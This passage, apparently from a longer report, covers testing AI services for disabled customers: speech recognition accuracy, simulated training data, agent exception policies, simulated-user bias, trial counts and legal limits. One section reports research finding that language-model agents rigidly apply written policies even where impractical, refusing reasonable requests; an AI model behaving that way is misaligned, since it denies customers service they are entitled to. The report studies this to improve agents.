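The people whom the software understood worst gained the most, but it still got nearly a third of their characters wrong. Nobody has tested whether that level of accuracy is usable in practice. Nguyen and colleagues advise using such systems to support human communication partners rather than replace them.

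The second competition also scores live transcription, which a phone agent needs. The Speech Accessibility Project (2026) offers prizes for the best combinations of speed and accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues' later live entries were almost as accurate as their offline ones. On ordinary processors, the typical wait for the first word plus the wait for the final text came to about 0.9 seconds.

Commercial products have improved too. The Speech Accessibility Project (2025) says Microsoft reported accuracy gains of 18% to 60%, depending on the speaker's disability, after adding the recordings to its training data. Huang (2026), Zoom's chief technology officer, reports in *What the Speech Accessibility Project teaches us about the future of speech* that Zoom's product got 5.7% of words wrong on the project's data, against 12% to 22% for seven rival products. Zoom ran this test itself and published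 only the overall figure, so a clinic choosing a phone agent can't tell from it how well the product recognizes the speech of people with severe cerebral palsy.

### Adapting to one customer

A speech recogniser can also learn from the customer who is using it. In *The Universal Personalizer*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use a few recordings of a speaker, with their transcripts, to help it recognise what she says next. The model does not need retraining for each person. Five recordings cut the word error rate from 16.3% to 11.3%, and 19 cut it to 9.5%. For people with severe speech impairments, the error rate with 19 recordings was still 26.7%.

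Using five recordings of someone else raised the error rate to 18.8%, higher than with no recordings at all. A bank that stored a customer's recordings would therefore have to stop using them when her husband called about the same account.

Retraining on one person's speech can achieve more, but it takes more of that person's time. The table comes from *Choosing a PEFT Variant for Per-Patient Dysarthric ASR* (2026), a study of one speaker with severe dysarthria after a stroke.

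| Recordings used | Characters wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 29.5% |
| 3–5 minutes | 22–23% |
| 10 minutes | 18.9% |
| 30 minutes | 14.2% |

Huber and Kernahan (2026) reached a word error rate of 15.8% for another speaker with 1.4 hours of recordings, in *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*. The rate fell to 9.7% with about 100 hours, which included corrections the speaker made in a phone app.

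Few customers would record 100 hours of speech, and people with weak voices tire quickly. Training a model on other speakers first reduces how much each person needs to record. In *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, a model first trained on other people with dysarthria did better with 128 of a person's recordings than a model without that training did with all 256. Artificial speech can also help. *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* (2025) used recordings from before a speaker's illness to generate impaired speech in the same voice, which cut character errors by a further 18%.

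These methods suit a bank or a clinic that often hears from the same person. They help a stranger at a drive-through only if her own phone runs the adapted model and sends her order as text. That would also spare her from giving every restaurant samples of her voice.

### Simulated streets and wheelchairs

A simulator can produce any number of pictures for training driving software. In *X-World*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) added 28 models of wheelchairs and canes to a driving simulator and produced 72,000 labelled images. They also collected 383 real pictures from online videos. The table gives scores on real pictures, out of 100, for a detector that had already been trained on a standard photo collection.

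| Extra training | Person in a wheelchair | Cane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | Not tested |
| Simulated pictures only | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| Real pictures only | 28.2 | 0.7 |
| Both | 30.3 | 1.8 |

The detector did much worse on real streets when it was trained only on simulated pictures. Adding simulated pictures to real ones improved its results by two points, but the collection was so small that the gain could be chance. The detector still detected almost no canes. *Towards Robust and Perceptual Inclusive Mobile Robots* (Ohn-Bar, 2023) reports that the best cane score in a later competition built on this work was about 8%.

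*WheelPose* (Huang, Pei and colleagues, 2024) had more success with 70,000 simulated pictures of wheelchair users. Training on them raised a model's score for finding people in real pictures from 35 to 69, and its score for locating joints such as elbows from 63 to 68. Training on simulated people without wheelchairs lowered the score for finding people to 31, so the wheelchairs probably made the difference. But the model scored only 3 on people who appeared small in the picture, and a car has to detect people from a distance.

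All the simulated people also had four limbs. Two wheelchair users with artificial legs told the researchers that the model should match their own bodies. One wanted it to adapt to the artificial limb, and the other wanted users to choose.

### Repeating rare examples

The easiest method is oversampling. If one trip in 2,000 involves a passenger who needs extra time, repeating each of those trips 100 times makes them about one in 21 of the trips in the training data. But if those trips come from only five people, with one trip each, the training data contains 500 copies of five people's behaviour. The model would learn nothing about a sixth person who moves differently, and it could become more confident in its mistakes, as with the wheelchair that travels backwards.

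Repetition also distorts the model's estimates. If the true chance that someone needs extra time is 1%, a model trained this way would estimate it at about 50%. That does little harm if the car only waits a bit longer, but it would be a serious fault if the car sent for a worker.

A related method gives mistakes on the rarer class more weight during training. Ahmed and colleagues did this with their wheelchair pictures, but it didn't close the gap between powered and manual wheelchairs.

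### Written rules for changing a rule

An agent that takes requests needs training in judgment as well as in recognition. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) found that language models tend to follow a written policy even when doing so is impractical or counterproductive. The researchers tried to correct this with ethical instructions in the prompt, step-by-step reasoning and further training on human decisions. The effects of the further training even carried over to new situations. They concluded that a model needs to learn how people make such decisions as well as what they decide.

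A company could therefore write its policy as worked examples with reasons. These might suit the hotel and gym agents described earlier.

| What the customer writes | What the agent should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Can my guide dog stay in the room?" | Say yes, without a fee | A "no pets" rule doesn't apply to service dogs |
| "I get lost in your cancellation form." | Cancel the membership in the chat | Offering another method costs almost nothing |
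| "I'll need a sign-language interpreter on Tuesday." | Pass it to a named employee and say when she will reply | Only a person should decide that the cost is too high |
| "My rabbit keeps me calm." | Apply the pet policy, and pass on any objection | The ADA's service-animal rule doesn't cover rabbits, but another law might |

The fourth example matters because an agent that learns to grant every exception is also faulty. A thief might claim a speech disability to avoid an identity check, so the agent should offer a different check instead of dropping the requirement. No list covers every request, so the policy also needs a default for unfamiliar ones, such as passing them to an employee.

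DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues did not set out to test disability requests, so a company would have to find out for itself whether its agent recognises such a request when the customer never mentions a disability.

### Software that plays the customer

Developers often test agents with simulated customers. They give a language model a character and a goal, have it talk to the agent, and check whether it achieved the goal. This can produce thousands of conversations overnight, so developers may be tempted to simulate customers with aphasia, a language difficulty often caused by a stroke.

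Simulated customers are easier to serve than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 people on the same customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative, too uniform in style and rarely frustrated or ambiguous, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. One reason, according to *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), is that the prompt fixes the customer's goal, so she can't give up. The distortion was concentrated in simulations of people who in reality didn't buy.

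That fault would be especially misleading in tests of how well an agent serves disabled callers. Suppose an agent understands 60 of 100 callers with unclear speech at the first attempt, and would understand the other 40 if they kept trying. If 30 of those 40 hang up, the real success rate is 70%. A test using simulated callers who never hang up would give a score of 100%.

Simulated customers may also understate the real differences between groups that a test for disabled customers needs to detect, according to a finding cited in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026). *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and concluded that the simulated users were an unreliable substitute. It grouped people by country, dialect and age, but not by disability.

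Researchers have also long used non-disabled people as substitutes. For *Insight* (2026), 11 sighted students tested a phone tool for blind people while looking away from the screen. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a review, found that many studies used authors, students or developers as stand-ins for disabled users, and that studies with disabled participants were usually small. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) warns that people may mistake such exercises for lived experience, and that the exercises can lower their opinion of what disabled people can do. A sighted student looking away from a phone also lacks the skill of someone who has used a screen reader for years.

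A company can still use simulated customers to find faults. If the agent refuses to allow a polite, patient simulated customer's guide dog, it will probably refuse a real customer's too. But success with simulated customers is weak evidence, and the company shouldn't count it towards a pass.

Systems perform worse in tests with real users. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had eight blind people use a computer agent in their own work for three weeks and collected 1,258 commands. GPT-5, the best of five models, completed 52.5% of them. Newer models have since overtaken it, so the method is now more useful than the score.

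### Choosing what to test, and with whom

The first step in a test plan is to list the needs that could arise at each stage of the service, using complaints, past incidents and advice from disabled people. Past incidents help identify needs that designers overlook. In October 2019, Starship Technologies paused its delivery robots at the University of Pittsburgh after one blocked a kerb ramp and a student in a wheelchair had to wait in the road. A list of collisions would not have included this incident, because the robot hit no one. The table shows part of such a plan.

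| Service | Need | What the tester does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Extra time to reach the car | Walks from her door at her own pace | The car leaves without her |
| Clinic kiosk | Check-in without sight | Arrives alone, with no instructions | She can't join the queue, or others hear her details |
| Phone agent | Unclear speech | Changes an appointment in his own words | The agent makes the wrong change or ends the call |
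| Phone agent | Relay call | Rings through an operator | The agent treats the call as fraud or hangs up |
| Chat agent | A change to a policy | Explains his difficulty without legal terms | The agent refuses or drops the request |

The second step is to recruit people who have these needs and pay them. Current customers are not enough, because people the service failed have often stopped using it. Disability organisations can help with recruitment. The tests must also be accessible, since travelling to a laboratory or reading a consent form can exclude the people a company is looking for. The Speech Accessibility Project's payments to caregivers are a good model for supporting testers who need help to take part.

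### How many trials are enough?

If a service fails a fraction p of the time, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n such trials, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the p that makes this chance 5%. For large n, that is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Thirty trials without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 10%. It takes 59 to show that it is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

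A company that recruits people with a 1-in-2,000 need can collect 299 trials in weeks, instead of waiting for about 600,000 ordinary trips.

This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Thirty rides by one person aren't, because a car that serves her properly once will probably do so again. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues advise counting speakers, not recordings. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ measures how similar one person's results are to each other. The table uses an invented ρ of 0.3 and assumes no failures.

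| Testers | Rides each | Equivalent independent rides | Failure rate could still be | Share of people the service always fails could still be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 31 | About 10% | 26% |
| 60 | 5 | 136 | About 2% | 5% |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | About 1% | 1% |

All three plans involve 300 rides, but the first could miss a fault that shuts out a quarter of the people with this need. The middle plan is probably the best compromise for many needs. At a hypothetical $100 a session, 60 testers for each of 20 needs would cost $120,000. A whole city may have fewer than 60 people with a very rare combination of disabilities. In that case, the company can only test with those it finds and make sure that a person can step in.

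A good service can also easily fail a test that allows no failures. A service that fails 0.5% of the time, half the limit, would complete 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. The company can decide beforehand to run more trials and allow some failures. To show a failure rate below 1%, it needs 473 trials if it allows one failure and 628 if it allows two.

### Setting the pass marks

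Each group of users needs its own pass mark, because the average can be excellent even when one group can't use the service at all. The mark should be stricter for failures that do more harm. For example, the limit on how often a car drives off with a passenger half in the door should be much lower than the limit on how often a chat agent has to ask a question twice.

The company should set the pass marks before it sees any results. Suppose a service has a true failure rate of 1% and engineers keep running 299-trial tests until one shows no failures. Each test has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance of a false pass within ten attempts is 40%. Nguyen and colleagues found that fixed rules and separate groups of testers stopped them from adopting changes that suited only one group. Their error rate on the competition's hidden test was about 1.29 times the rate for the group they had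 used to choose between versions.

Testers should also use tasks that were not in the training data. Nguyen and colleagues' analysis model got 6.4% of characters wrong when new speakers said new sentences, but 2.6% when the sentences were in its training data. A company that tests its agent on its training phrases will think the agent is better than it is.

Setting a separate pass mark for each group makes a good service more likely to fail. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of 20 groups' tests, it has only a 12% chance of passing all 20. It would be better to repair the service for the groups whose tests it failed, and retest it with new people from those groups, than to go back to an average, as managers will be tempted to do.

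### Testing the handover to a person

For many customers, the company will rely on an employee to step in when the software fails, so the test has to include that employee. Suppose a phone agent fails on 30 of every 100 calls from people with very unclear speech. If no more than one of the 100 calls should end without help, the handover has to work for at least 29 of those 30.

Testers need to start where the system fails, using only what a customer would have. Someone whose speech the agent can't understand should try to reach an employee without being told which word or key works. The company should record whether the tester got through, how long it took, whether he had to repeat everything, and whether the employee solved the problem. It should run some of these tests at night and at busy times.

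If the agent fails on 30% of calls, a company would need about 200 calls to observe 59 handovers. Engineers can save time by making the agent fail on purpose, but they should also check some natural failures, because the agent may not detect its own misunderstandings.

The same problem arises with cameras. If a person checked the 30% of pictures on which Ahmed and colleagues' best model was least confident, the model would still put about 1.4% of all passengers in the wrong category. Ahmed and colleagues suggest using such a model only to prepare a boarding checklist or ask for confirmation, because a picture can't show whether a wheelchair will fit a securement system.

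The measure for physical help is how long a worker takes to arrive and whether the worker can do the job. If a remote agent answers in ten seconds but the passenger is still waiting for someone to lift her wheelchair, the handover isn't complete.

### Testing again after an update

An update that improves average results can harm a small group. Several of the changes that Nguyen and colleagues tried made no difference overall but worsened results for slow or severely affected speakers. After adding the new recordings, Microsoft re-ran its tests of typical speech to make sure that performance hadn't dropped. Companies should likewise re-test their software for each disability group whenever they change it for everyone else.

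Recruiting 60 people per need for every monthly update would be impractical, but a company can save earlier trials and replay them. Kodandaram and colleagues similarly reran their blind participants' commands on four other models. Replaying works well for a single command or a recorded sentence, but less well for a conversation, because a real caller would respond differently if the updated system asked a new question. A sensible compromise is to replay everything after each update and bring testers back after big changes.

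Retesting should include the machines in use as well as the software. Quest's three-finger swipe worked on some of its kiosks but not on others, and a test at headquarters would have missed that.

### How does a system learn that someone needs help?

Training is of little use if the system doesn't know which customer has the need. A company can ask every customer about their needs, let customers save them in a profile, or infer them from camera and microphone data.

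Saved settings are the most respectful method for regular customers, because a passenger who sets "extra time at pickup" once doesn't have to explain herself again. But first-time customers and guests riding on someone else's account have no profile, and a person with multiple sclerosis may need a ramp only on some days. Many people who need help don't think of themselves as disabled, so the setting should describe the help rather than the condition.

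A system can reach customers with rare needs by asking everyone. A booking app could ask "Do you need more time or help to get in?" with "no" already selected. The question takes each customer a moment, and no one has to identify as disabled to see it.

Inferring customers' needs takes no effort from them, but when a need is rare, most of the people the software flags may not have it. Suppose about five in 10,000 passengers need extra time, and the software detects 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. In 10,000 trips, it would correctly flag about five people and wrongly flag about 500. Such mistakes are harmless if the car only asks whether passengers need more time, but a mistake can cost someone a ride if the car cancels because the software wrongly predicts that a wheelchair won't fit.

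The ADA limits what a business may ask customers about disability. Under the Justice Department's notes to the 1991 Title III rule, a business may not try to identify disabilities unnecessarily, for example by asking about epilepsy or mental illness on a shop's credit application. When it isn't obvious what a service dog is for, staff may ask whether the customer needs the dog because of a disability and what task it does. They may not ask what the disability is or demand documentation. Venues that sell tickets for wheelchair spaces can't require proof of disability.

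Asking what help someone needs is therefore much safer than asking about their health. "Would you like the car to wait longer?" is almost certainly lawful, because the company needs the answer to provide the service. "Do you have a disability?" is riskier, especially if the company can't explain how it will use the answer. The rules predate software that guesses whether someone is disabled, so it is arguable whether a camera that labels passengers as disabled is an unnecessary attempt to identify them. A company would find it easier to defend a camera that measures whether a wheelchair fits the ramp. The Title III rule also doesn't require anyone to accept help, so the system should offer it without imposing it.

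Privacy law also limits the collection and use of speech data. The Speech Accessibility Project, based at the University of Illinois, can't recruit residents of Illinois, Texas or Washington because of those states' privacy laws. The three states have about 15% of the US population. Illinois's biometric privacy law covers voiceprints and lets individuals sue. A company that stored callers' voices to adapt to them would have to consider the same laws. In the European Union, a label such as "dysarthria" would be health data, which companies generally can't process without explicit consent or another specific legal ground.

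Most services would probably do best to ask every customer whether they need help, let customers save their answers, and use sensors only to decide when to ask again. A company should keep the answers separate from marketing and pricing data and delete them on request. Otherwise, customers may reasonably decide not to answer.

### Who pays for testing, and who publishes the results?

Five large technology companies share the cost of collecting speech data, and other companies can use it if they sign an agreement. The work described here includes no comparable arrangement for passengers who need help at a kerb or customers at a kiosk. Liu and colleagues' Montréal pictures, for example, show students, not people who use mobility aids. Robotaxi companies could similarly split the cost of a panel of disabled testers without sharing their driving software.

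Regulators ask for plans and reports more often than for test results. Neither Britain's permit scheme nor California's reporting rules set a pass mark for serving disabled passengers, and Waymo doesn't report in its safety plan how often its features work. The ADA doesn't require a company to test its service with disabled people before opening.

A useful public report would give, for each need, the number of testers, trials and failures, and how long it took to reach a person. When a need has very few testers, the results could identify them, so the company could publish results for a larger group and give the details to the regulator in confidence.

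Lawyers might advise against collecting such figures. A test that shows the service failing deaf customers is evidence that the company knew of the problem, and a court setting a penalty considers whether the company could have anticipated the need. But the same factor favours a company that tested, found the fault and fixed it. Regulators could make testing less risky by asking every company for the same figures, so that companies that look for faults don't appear worse than the rest.
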